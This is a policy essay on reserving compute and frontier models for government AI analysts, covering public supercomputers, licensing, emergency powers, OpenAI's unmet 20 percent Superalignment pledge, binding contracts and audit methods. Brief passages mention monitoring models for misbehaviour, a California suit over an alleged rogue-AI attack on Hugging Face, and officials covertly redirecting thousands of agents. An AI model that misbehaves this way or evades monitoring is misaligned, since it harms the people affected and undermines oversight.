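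Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. In October, the research firm Artificial Analysis revised its index to give 60 percent of the weight to questions that were private or had hidden answers. The leader's margin over the strongest open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, ITHome reports. That comparison counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, though its developer had not yet published its parameters. Among models whose parameters were already public, the best scored 32, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of all models on one of the nine tests, so losing access to closed models would set analysts back more on some tasks than on others.

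Some work needs a capable model but not the strongest one. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* thinks an experienced programmer could work well with an open-weight model as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5, however far ahead the best models are. Such a model would probably also be good enough to trace sources or check a memo's arithmetic.

Analysts also need chips to run these models. GLM-5 takes roughly 1,490 gigabytes of memory, according to freeCodeCamp's *GPT-5.4 vs GLM-5*, which would fill about 11 Nvidia H200 chips. Renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $290,000 a year, or $4.3 million if rents rose 15-fold. One copy can serve many users at once, so cloud companies can sell access to it by the token. But everyone would be competing for the same chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic already take about a third of the compute coming online this year, according to Dylan Patel,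 founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Chinese models may soon fall further behind. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with the companies told The Business Times that stronger safeguards against distillation had already helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which might now appear in early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

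These delays suggest that withdrawing the best models would also hold back the open-weight ones. Open-weight developers could no longer distil the withdrawn models, so they would lose one way of catching up just as the leader's research sped up. Even if they stayed only four months behind, that gap would equal 40 months of ordinary progress if the frontier moved ten times faster. Open-weight models would then help analysts with general questions about the economy or a treaty, but would be of little use for predicting what the hidden models might do next.

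### Limiting the gap between internal and released models

Neither IFP's four steps nor Amodei's waiting period sets a maximum gap between the models a developer uses and the ones it sells. Some existing policies may widen that gap. The employees' open letter, which Clark reprints, refers to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". If rules apply only when a developer releases a model, the developer can avoid them by using the model only internally, so stricter release rules make selling less attractive.

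Amodei's speed limit would encourage developers to give outsiders access to their strongest models. During the wait, a developer could not use its new model for AI research, which is the main reason to keep it internal. It could still run older models on the same chips, but customers would pay more for the new one. Plan A's capability ceiling would limit the gap between internal and public models more directly, since no company could use a model above it, and published research would leave companies with less to hide.

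A government could also require developers to offer any model to outsiders within a fixed time of first using it for research. Sixty days would be a modest delay at today's pace, but in Dean's forecast AI research runs at 50 times its ordinary speed by the third quarter of 2027, when 60 days would equal about eight years of ordinary progress. A limit on how much more capable unreleased models could be than those offered to outsiders would work better at that speed, but evaluators would need regular access to the unreleased models to measure the difference.

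A rule that forced developers to sell a model like Mythos Preview to everyone would conflict with security. Developers could instead offer it to approved users, or block only its dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking. Project Glasswing already gives access to approved users, but Anthropic chooses them. A programme for public analysis would need to admit ministries, universities and newspapers, and someone other than the developer would have to choose the participants, because a developer could leave out its critics.

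A developer could meet a release deadline and still sell almost no access, by charging a very high price or by capping use as Google did with Meta. To help analysts, the rule would also have to set a price and an amount of use, which would make it a reserve that included the newest model.

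## Whether government compute could serve as the reserve

A government with its own chips could run its analysts on a public machine, so developers racing each other would not have to give up any chips. The scientists and companies who now use public machines would lose time on them, but delaying a climate model by a week would not help one developer overtake another.

### What governments have

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computing, data and models from public and private partners. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure (Government Executive, 2026). NSF counts more than 800 projects so far. The new centre that will run NAIRR gets $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026). Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR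 Permanent*, a blog post by a company that serves grant applicants, puts the programme's total capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS. If that figure is for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, it is equivalent to fewer than 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

The Department of Energy has much more compute. Its Genesis Mission is meant to join the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments into one platform for AI-driven science. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, puts the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs (4,000 exaFLOPs) in total, on about 230 megawatts. That total counts low-precision operations, so it is not comparable with the NAIRR figure. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps notes on supercomputers, puts two of the mission's new machines, Lux and Equinox, at about 10,000 chips each, and points out that the mission started without new money. Nvidia announced in October 2025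 that a third, Solstice, would have 100,000. Oracle and Nvidia are partners in Equinox and Solstice, according to slides from the Department of Energy (2026), so the government may not have those machines to itself.

Britain's AI Research Resource is smaller. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a page from UKRI, the country's main public research funder. Zenith in Cambridge has recently replaced an older machine. The government has committed £1 billion to expand the resource twentyfold between January 2025 and 2030. The world's AI compute has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate it would be nearly 120 times as large after five years. Britain could therefore meet its target and still see its share of the total shrink by a factor of about six.

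The European Union had 30,324 AI chips in service in its shared supercomputers in January 2026 and another 27,104 on the way, according to Axner (2026). It is building 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with data and user support. Pelegrin (2026), in *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories*, expects the largest to have around 25,000 advanced chips each and puts total investment in supercomputers and AI factories at about €10 billion from 2021 to 2027. Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The EU also plans "gigafactories" that would each have more than 100,000 chips and cost €4 to €5 billion.

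California has not yet built its planned public computing cluster, CalCompute. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) sets up a consortium to plan the cluster, with a report due by 1 January 2027. These provisions take effect only when the legislature funds them, and the legislature had not done so by May 2026, according to the campaign group California Compute. Another group asked for donations on the funding site Manifund so that it could write the report itself.

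The government institutes that test AI models work closest to the subject a reserve would study. The British government promised its institute priority access to the national machines when founding it in 2023. IFP proposes a minimum of $84 million a year for the American institute, CAISI. That is less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. If the 184 staff IFP wants cost $250,000 each, about $38 million would remain, enough to rent some 1,450 chips all year at $3 an hour each. CAISI would need many of those chips for testing models.

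### Who may use the machines

None of these programmes lists forecasting or policy analysis for government among its purposes. NAIRR supports research and education. ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, a page from the Argonne laboratory's computing centre, lists fusion, nuclear energy, materials, quantum science and national security. A ministry could apply for time in Britain or Europe, but it would compete with scientists on scientific terms. A recent British competition for time on Isambard-AI admitted public-sector applicants but limited projects to scientific priorities such as medical research and fusion, according to the government's guidance, *AI open access call* (2026). The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys the machines, admits public authorities to its scientific calls but not its industrial ones, according to its *FAQs*.

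European computing time is free for public authorities, but the European Union's 2021 regulation on the joint undertaking requires most users to share what they learn under open-science rules. A foreign ministry seeking confidential advice on its fallback positions for an AI treaty could not do that.

Applications also take time. Peer review takes four months for a regular European allocation and six for the largest, although the route for AI projects takes one month. Britain's competition closed on 17 July, and the first projects could start on 24 August. In the United States, small NAIRR allocations get a decision within two weeks and larger ones by the end of the following month, according to Granted AI. In a takeoff lasting three months, a ministry that had to apply for compute could lose a month or more.

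Emergency clauses would be faster. The European regulation requires the joint undertaking's director to give direct access to projects that the EU considers essential for its security and defence, or that respond to emergencies and crises. It also allows special rules for projects that the EU considers strategic, which could give a standing analysis service compute time before any emergency. British officials can pause other users' access to make room for "urgent national requirements". A takeoff could plausibly qualify under either the European or the British emergency clause, so these clauses are the closest thing to a reserve that governments already have. But nobody has said in advance that it would qualify, and officials might argue about it during the weeks when they most needed the analysts.

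### How many analysts the machines could run

The number of agents a machine can run depends on how fast each agent works. At 100 tokens a second per agent, a chip might run ten. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 has much faster agents and needs three H100s to run two of them. The table applies both rates and counts every chip as one H100, which understates the newer machines:

| Machine | Chips | Agents at ten per chip | Agents at Dean's rate |
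|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 54,000 | 3,600 |
| Equinox | about 10,000 | 100,000 | 6,700 |
| Largest planned European AI factory | about 25,000 | 250,000 | 17,000 |
| Solstice, as announced | 100,000 | 1 million | 67,000 |

Three hundred analysts would use between 0.6 and 8 percent of Isambard-AI. The 5,000 agents who might prepare memos for 50 senior officials would need between a tenth of the machine and more than its full capacity. The largest award in the British competition, 1.4 million chip-hours, equals 160 chips running for a year, enough to support 1,600 agents at the higher rate or about 107 at Dean's.

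Public machines are much smaller than a frontier developer's. One percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be three times the size of Isambard-AI. Public machines could still run a few hundred analysts, but their size is a serious limit if the government wants to design, test and train better ones. The high estimate for that work, $2.8 billion a year, would rent more than 100,000 chips at $3 an hour, about as many as Solstice is supposed to have. Even allowing for the seller's profit in that figure, only the largest planned machines could do the work, and the scientists using them would lose much of their time on them.

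### What chips alone lack

To use 5,000 idle chips for AI analysis, a government also needs a capable model, people who can run it, data for it to read and an official who wants the answers.

Public computing centres have good engineers and train scientists to use the machines, but they don't employ people who know what a finance minister needs on short notice. IFP would put some of CAISI's own staff inside AI companies. These staff could tell the analysts which questions are worth asking and learn things that aren't public. If CAISI had only 184 people, it could not also supply the human auditors that a large analysis service would need.

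The most useful government data, such as tax records and intelligence reports, generally can't go onto a machine that students and private companies share. Some centres have begun to deal with this. The Swedish machine Arrhenius has a separate section for sensitive data, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The American platform looks better suited, since the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes software that lets many agents work together on both open and classified systems. Its stated aims are scientific discovery, national security and energy, but the software could presumably also run agents that compare policies.

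Of the things a public reserve lacks, a customer may be the hardest to supply. Without anyone like the commanders who wanted wartime analysts, the reserve could easily use good chips to produce reports that nobody reads, as happened with the Chicago committees' reports. A government would therefore do better to start with an office that already has questions, such as a treasury or a national security staff, and give it a small allotment of chips. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to warn senior leaders when Chinese AI development becomes an imminent risk. Those leaders are an obvious customer, and AI analysts could help the agencies with that task now.

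### Getting a model onto government machines

Open-weight models are the easiest to get, because the government would need nobody's permission to run them. Isambard-AI has enough memory for several hundred copies of a large one. But these models trail the best closed ones by months, so they would mainly suit ordinary policy work.

A developer could instead license a copy of a closed model to run on the government's own chips. OpenAI set a precedent in January 2025 when it agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories.

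A developer that grants a licence, unlike one that contributes to a reserve, gives up no chips. It therefore avoids the delay that made lending chips a losing move in the game between two racing developers, and would come out ahead even before the government paid it anything. The remaining drawbacks are the risk of theft and the engineers' time needed to adapt the model, since a model tuned for one company's chips may run badly on another's.

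The risk of model theft could be large. IFP expects spies, rival companies and AI agents to want developers' models more as AI research becomes automated, and each extra site that holds a copy gives them another place to steal it from. IFP recommends that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting models and test them in a government facility. If they did this before a takeoff, the same facility could hold a licensed model for the analysts. If the government waited, it would have to ask a developer to put its most valuable property in a facility with no security record.

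A licence also has to cover future models, because a single copy would soon be out of date in a takeoff. The developer might agree to supply each new model within a fixed time, but the government would need contracts and audits to enforce this.

### Priority orders in an emergency

If a developer refused, the American government might be able to compel it to sell. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders, without charging the government more than comparable buyers. In March 2020 President Trump used the act to make General Motors build ventilators, and the company finished 30,000 about five months later. An order for AI analysts would need no new factory, so the developer could in principle fill it within days by moving other customers down the queue.

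The act applies only to national defence, which it defines to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. An assessment of whether a new model could attack the power grid would therefore probably qualify, but a study of how to tax AI companies probably would not. The developer could also choose which chips to use, and it might take them from paying customers rather than from its own research, which would suit both sides.

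Obtaining the model is the bigger problem. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders under the Defense Production Act, a company may ordinarily refuse to supply something that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, unless the department directs otherwise. A model kept entirely internal would seem to qualify. The act is therefore strongest for models already on sale, where the government needs it least, and the department would have to overrule the company to obtain an internal one. The company would surely go to court, and the case might outlast the takeoff. Congress also has to renew most of the act every few years.

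Governments elsewhere are in an even weaker position. The British and European emergency clauses apply to public machines, so governments could use them to free chips but not to obtain a frontier model to run on those chips.

### Who would control the analysts

A public reserve replaces the developer's influence over the advice with the government's. Voters would have good reason to doubt a president's AI analysts when they reported that the president's AI policy was working. Whoever controls the compute could choose questions likely to get flattering answers, withhold unwelcome ones, or assign thousands of agents to help win the next election.

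Officials have always been able to distort the work of human analysts, but AI makes it easier because fewer people have to go along with it. Suppose a minister wants a report distorted, and each of the 20 human analysts working on it has an independent 10 percent chance of telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does is 88 percent. If a single administrator can change the instructions of 5,000 agents, and nobody else knows, the chance falls to 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a large AI staff would protect less against misuse than a much smaller human one.

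Finnveden proposes a non-partisan agency modeled on the Congressional Budget Office, which serves both parties in Congress and does not answer to the president. Both parties have an interest in keeping that office honest because either may soon need it. An AI agency could likewise give the opposition the same access to its analysts as the government, and require a second person's approval and a permanent record for any change to the analysts' instructions. It could also publish its forecasts so that anyone could compare them with events. These rules would be easy to adopt, but the budget office took years to build its reputation, and a president who disliked the agency's advice could still try to cut its funding or replace its head.

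Forecasts about an unreleased model or a rival country's plans have to stay classified for a while, so outsiders can't score them until they are declassified. Publishing them after a fixed delay would help. So would letting a few legislators from each party see the classified work immediately, as they already do with some intelligence. In a fast takeoff, though, the important decisions might be made before the delay ends, and voters would have to trust those legislators.

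Some people would go further and have the government run its own frontier AI project, which would solve the problem of getting the models. Europe's planned gigafactories are meant for training very large models, so the idea is not fanciful. But one gigafactory costs about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in six or seven weeks, so keeping up would take many of them. Success would also be dangerous, because a state that already has an army and a police force would have the strongest AI as well, and nobody outside would have a comparable system to check it. Developers pose a similar danger. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between a company's internal models and everyone else's until the company has far too much power.

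Safeguards for a government project could include training its models to refuse unlawful orders, giving courts and the legislature access to the logs, and releasing models to outside researchers soon after officials begin to use them. A reserve that only runs models made by others needs fewer safeguards because it can't produce a system that nobody else has. That is a good reason to prefer this smaller scheme. IFP argues that only elected leaders have the legitimacy to redirect resources on a large scale. It also argues that managing the pace of rapid AI progress would require a public authority that rival parties, industry, the media and other governments all trust, but no such authority exists yet for AI.

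Spreading the reserve among several owners would make capture harder. California's law calls for housing CalCompute within the University of California as far as possible, so a state university could run AI analysts that no federal official controls. Allied governments could also check one another's forecasts. But each extra owner adds a place where someone could steal a licensed model. A sensible compromise would be to keep licensed models at a few secure sites and let universities, legislatures and states run open-weight ones. Their analysts would be some months behind, but they could still catch many of the mistakes and distortions in the government's published work.

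## How a promise of compute could be made binding

Even a government with its own chips would need developers to supply the newest models and, for the largest jobs, more chips. A developer might agree to supply both while competition was mild, then change its mind once every chip seemed to matter. OpenAI's 2023 promise, the best known of this kind, failed long before any takeoff.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

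In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and further down the page described this as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI gave no schedule for providing the compute. It also didn't explain whether "secured" meant only the chips it was already using or included those on order.

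Less than a year later, OpenAI dissolved the team, which then had about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, based on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, that it never got close to 20 percent. The team received chips through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When it asked for more between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources agreed about the shortfall but disagreed about whether the trouble began before or after Sutskever's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

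One source said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total tripled every year, which is roughly the pace Dwarkesh Patel gives for developers. The readings that Kahn's source mentioned, and the most generous one, then give very different amounts:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
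|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's total | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 20% |
| 20% of the first year's total, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| 5% of the first year's total, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the first year's total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.5% |

After three years of tripling, the company has 2,700 units, and 20 units are 0.74 percent of them. The team gets 40 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. On the last reading, OpenAI might not have broken its promise yet, because the four years end in July 2027.

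In 2024 five senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking towards giving safety research 20 percent of its compute and, if it did not plan to reach that figure, what share safety research was getting. Senator Schatz's office published their letter. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to give 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), but he gave no current percentage. He also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company. In a post quoted by NDTV (2024), Altman likewise promised "at least 20%" for "safety efforts across the entire company".

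Altman's post left out the words "secured to date", so read literally it promised much more compute. It also widened the purpose, which made the promise much easier to keep. OpenAI had some basis for the wider purpose, because it said in the 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But the same announcement described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. Counting that existing work would have let OpenAI meet part of the target without doing anything new.

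Whether monitoring counts as safety work greatly affects how much a compute promise requires. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the company's estimate that watching its models for misbehaviour adds about 20 percent to the compute used. At that rate, a developer that uses 100 units to run agents uses another 20 to monitor them, which is 17 percent of the total. If it counted monitoring as safety work, it could nearly meet a 20 percent promise without doing any alignment research. Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6 percent of its research compute used a much stricter definition.

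OpenAI appears never to have published how much of the 20 percent it has delivered. It has since made a much smaller promise that is easier to check, a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project. The UK's AI Security Institute created this fund for independent research, and OpenAI named an outside organisation to help administer the grant. The recipients can tell whether the money has arrived, and OpenAI can't take it back when a product team wants more chips.

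### Promises since then

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers called in the journal *Science* for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This was better than OpenAI's formula because the amount set aside would grow with the budget. But a research budget also pays for staff. A company that spent 60 percent of its budget on compute and 40 percent on people could reach one third through salaries alone and give its safety researchers no chips. The proposal was also only a recommendation, so companies could ignore it without breaking a promise.

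Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change was lawful because Anthropic could amend its own policy. A company's own policy is therefore a poor way to guarantee a compute reserve, which would matter most when the company's lead was small.

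OpenAI's pledge on embedded evaluators became narrower when it was turned into agreements. In September 2026 Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to let outsiders work inside the company, and promised them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which study the behaviour and safety of AI models. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no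 standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen access over time.

Some of the contract terms are still worth copying. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. A compute auditor would need at least the right to publish such a refusal. As ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes them, none of the four current assignments includes checking how OpenAI divides its chips.

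OpenAI also presents these assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company is expected to set up internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own, as Business Standard's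 *US AI accord* points out.

The accord probably made it harder for OpenAI to avoid outside assessment, so an unenforceable promise can have some effect. But the signatories promised nothing about how they would divide their compute, and a company that thought it was about to win the race might see little harm to its reputation in breaking such a promise.

### What the promise has to settle

Each of these cases left open at least one question that a developer could later answer in its own favour. For a reserve of one percent, the answers might look like this:

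| Question | Loose answer | Firm answer |
|---|---|---|
| A share of what? | The compute secured to date | All the chip-hours the company owns or rents, including through subsidiaries |
| Measured when? | Over four years | Every month, against that month's total |
| Who goes short first? | None given | The developer cuts its own research and sales before the reserve |
| For whose use? | Safety efforts across the company | Analysts chosen by an outside trustee, using the newest model the developer uses itself |
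| Who checks? | The company | An auditor who can see the bills and publish disagreements |
| What follows a breach? | Bad publicity | Delivery of the missing hours, and a payment larger than the gain |
| Who can change the terms? | The company | The company and the trustee together |

The timing needs to be this strict because a takeoff could be short. A developer that promised one percent averaged over a year could deliver nothing during a three-month takeoff and make up the difference afterwards. Saving compute hours before the takeoff would not help much. If compute tripled every year, as in the earlier example, one percent of the first three years' compute would total 13 units, less than half a percent of the fourth year's 2,700.

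A promise of chip-hours is also safer than a promise of money. Suppose Anthropic provided its one percent, about $400 million a year, as credits at customer prices. At the 80 percent profit margin that Patel guesses, the analysts would get compute that costs Anthropic only $80 million to provide. If the price of compute rose during the takeoff, a fixed sum would buy even less. The contract should also count an hour on an old chip as less than an hour on a new one, or the developer could fill the reserve with its oldest machines.

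The penalty has to be larger than the gain from cheating after allowing for the chance of getting away with it:

penalty × chance of being caught > gain from withholding the chips

At Patel's guessed margin, Anthropic could sell that one percent for about $2 billion a year. If it had an even chance of being caught, the penalty for withholding the chips all year would have to exceed $4 billion to deter it. A developer that thought the chips might decide the race would value them much more, and perhaps no plausible fine would be enough. It would be better if the developer never controlled the reserved chips.

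### Contracts with a cloud provider or trustee

A public announcement like OpenAI's probably gives nobody a right to sue. American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if the other side gave something in return, so a team that expected free chips would have a weak case. A government or foundation could solve this by paying the developer for the reserve.

Developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, which makes a stronger arrangement possible:

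1. The developer and its cloud provider amend their rental contract so that one percent of each month's chip-hours goes straight to an account controlled by a trustee, such as a university or foundation.
2. The developer pays for those hours, and the trustee decides which analysts may use them.
3. In a shortage, the provider cuts the developer's own hours before the trustee's.
4. The developer and the provider can't change these terms without the trustee's consent.

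OpenAI's managers could refuse the Superalignment team's requests because they controlled the chips. Under this contract, a developer that wanted its chips back would have to persuade the provider, a separate company, to break its promise too, and the trustee would notice within hours. The contract should also let a court order the provider to deliver the chips, because compensation would be of little use if nobody was selling compute.

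The provider might still side with the developer, which could be one of its largest customers. It also sees only the chips it rents out, so if the developer uses several providers, it can't tell whether the trustee's chips amount to one percent of the developer's total. The contract also wouldn't give the trustee a model, so the developer would have to license each new one within a fixed time for use on the trustee's chips. This would raise the same security problems as a licence for a government machine.

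### Charters and foundation ownership

A company could write the reserve into its charter, which is normally harder to change than a policy because stockholders have to vote on any change. Directors who ignored the reserve would be violating the charter, and some stockholders could sue. But the analysts, who would be harmed, normally could not sue, and stockholders who wanted the company to win the race would have little reason to.

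The board of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, could in principle direct the company to set aside compute. The foundation kept control of the business under an October 2025 agreement with regulators. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at $130 billion. The regulators who approved the agreement could also have made a compute reserve one of its conditions.

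The OpenAI nonprofit's record gives some reason to doubt that it could enforce such a promise. Its board removed Altman in November 2023, but the staff rebelled and he returned within days. Formal control was not enough to make the decision last. A board would face similar pressure if it ordered the company to give up chips during a takeoff.

The foundation also committed $25 billion to causes such as health and AI resilience in October 2025, without giving a time frame. That would be $5 billion a year if spent over five years, but only $500 million a year over fifty. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion within a year. This is only 4 percent of the total, but outsiders will be able to check whether the foundation keeps the pledge.

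### Licences, permits and public purchases

Governments can make a reserve a condition of something the developer wants. A ministry that buys a developer's products could require a fixed number of agent-hours on the newest model, with priority over other customers in a shortage. IFP wants CAISI to have the power to contract directly with developers, and CAISI could use it to buy a reserve for analysts. A developer that broke the contract would lose the government's business, but that threat is weaker if its other customers already want more than it can supply.

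Governments may have more leverage when developers need permission to build. Public opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of American data centre projects. IFP proposes special industrial zones where developers would get permits faster after negotiating enforceable agreements with host communities. It suggests that communities could ask for, among other things, compute for local institutions such as universities. One percent of a 100,000-chip data centre would be 1,000 chips, enough to run 10,000 agents at ten per chip. A state university could use these agents to analyse policy for the state legislature.

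The government loses most of its leverage once the developer has its permit. To keep it, the government would need a permit that had to be renewed, or the right to shut off part of the site if the developer stopped delivering the promised compute. Each permit would also cover only one site, so a developer could build the next one somewhere with easier terms. A national licence for training or using frontier models would avoid this problem, but the United States has none, and creating one mainly to obtain a reserve would be disproportionate.

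### Laws and audits

A law could bind every developer at once, which would remove a racing developer's main reason to refuse to promise compute. Existing laws concern safety practices. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bans materially misleading statements about their compliance. Fines are up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks, and Illinois's SB 315 combines such duties with audits.

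SB 53 would already let a developer make its own promise binding. If it wrote a one percent reserve into its framework as a safety measure, the state could plausibly fine it for failing to deliver. But the developer could amend the framework without anyone else's consent, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days, about a third of a three-month takeoff.

California is also testing whether older consumer law covers safety promises. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI and its foundation over the attack on Hugging Face. The state argues that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public with its statements about safe development, and that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance. It is asking a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public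 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

No court has ruled on the case. If California wins, developers will have more reason to keep their public promises, but also more reason to make vague ones. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation. For the fines to match the $2 billion Anthropic could earn by selling one percent of its compute, a court would have to find 800,000 violations, which might be possible only if it counted each person misled as a separate violation. The court's power to order changes would matter more than the fines.

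A law requiring developers to reserve a fixed share of their compute would need reliable figures for each developer's total. IFP found that American law requires almost no disclosure of how companies divide their compute. It wants companies to publish breakdowns but doesn't recommend requiring them to, because it would limit legal mandates to information about managing risk. That limit is reasonable for a transparency law, but a reserve would need at least a confidential report of each company's total. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential reports on risks from the models they use internally, and Congress could add total compute to those reports. Some legislators also want independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The same auditors could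 check whether developers are keeping the reserve.

Even so, the law might come too late. In January 2024 the American government used the Defense Production Act to collect information from frontier developers. That September it proposed a permanent reporting rule, but never finalised it.

### Agreements between rivals

Developers could make their promises depend on one another. Each would sign the same contract with a trustee, and the contract would take effect only once all of them had signed. In the game between two racing developers, neither would have to reserve chips alone, so the first to sign would lose nothing, and both would gain once the second signed.

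American antitrust law makes a joint promise risky. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a deal to hold one percent of everyone's chips off the market could look like such a restriction, especially if prices then rose. The companies could answer that the chips would still be in use and that the public would benefit. But in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety. Separate contracts with a trustee might not help, since a court could treat them as one agreement.

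IFP has proposed a solution to a similar problem. It wants the American competition authorities to confirm that developers may share information about attempts to copy their models, and Congress to put this protection into law. A pending bill would only give companies a defence to raise in court, probably after a long and expensive exchange of documents. IFP would change the bill to require judges to dismiss cases over such sharing promptly. This protection would not cover a shared reserve, so Congress would need to add one that did. The accord's signatories, who have agreed to meet regularly about standards, could ask for it together.

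A reserve required by law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with each other.

### Checking where the compute goes

An auditor would have to check how many chip-hours the analysts received, how many the developer had in total, and what the reserved chips were doing. If a trustee controls the reserved chips, it can count the analysts' hours itself. The developer's total is harder to check, but bills, rental contracts and electricity records already contain much of the evidence. Anthropic now has to publish audited accounts, so its accountants already check its compute spending. An auditor could estimate the total by dividing that spending by the average cost of a chip-hour. A developer could still hide some compute by having a partner rent it, but it would risk a fraud case. IFP thinks domestic enforcement of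 rules on AI research may be feasible today without new technology, because companies fear legal action.

Rival countries can't rely on each other's courts, and rival companies may not trust each other's accountants. IFP describes four kinds of technology that could help:

- **Metering.** Devices in a data centre record its power use and similar signals. Training tends to draw more power than inference, in large synchronised peaks, so the meter can suggest which of them is running without revealing any data.
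- **Chip mechanisms.** Secure parts of the chip report what code it is running. Current chips can do this only to a limited extent.
- **Spot checks.** An inspector reruns a small sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.
- **AI inspectors.** A trusted AI system examines confidential records, reports only whether the other side kept the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

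An inspector can spot-check a developer's reports by rerunning a random sample of its jobs. If 10 percent of the jobs are misreported, rerunning 22 gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false report. If only 1 percent are misreported, the inspector needs to rerun about 230 for the same chance. These figures assume that the developer has declared every job and can't predict which ones the inspector will choose.

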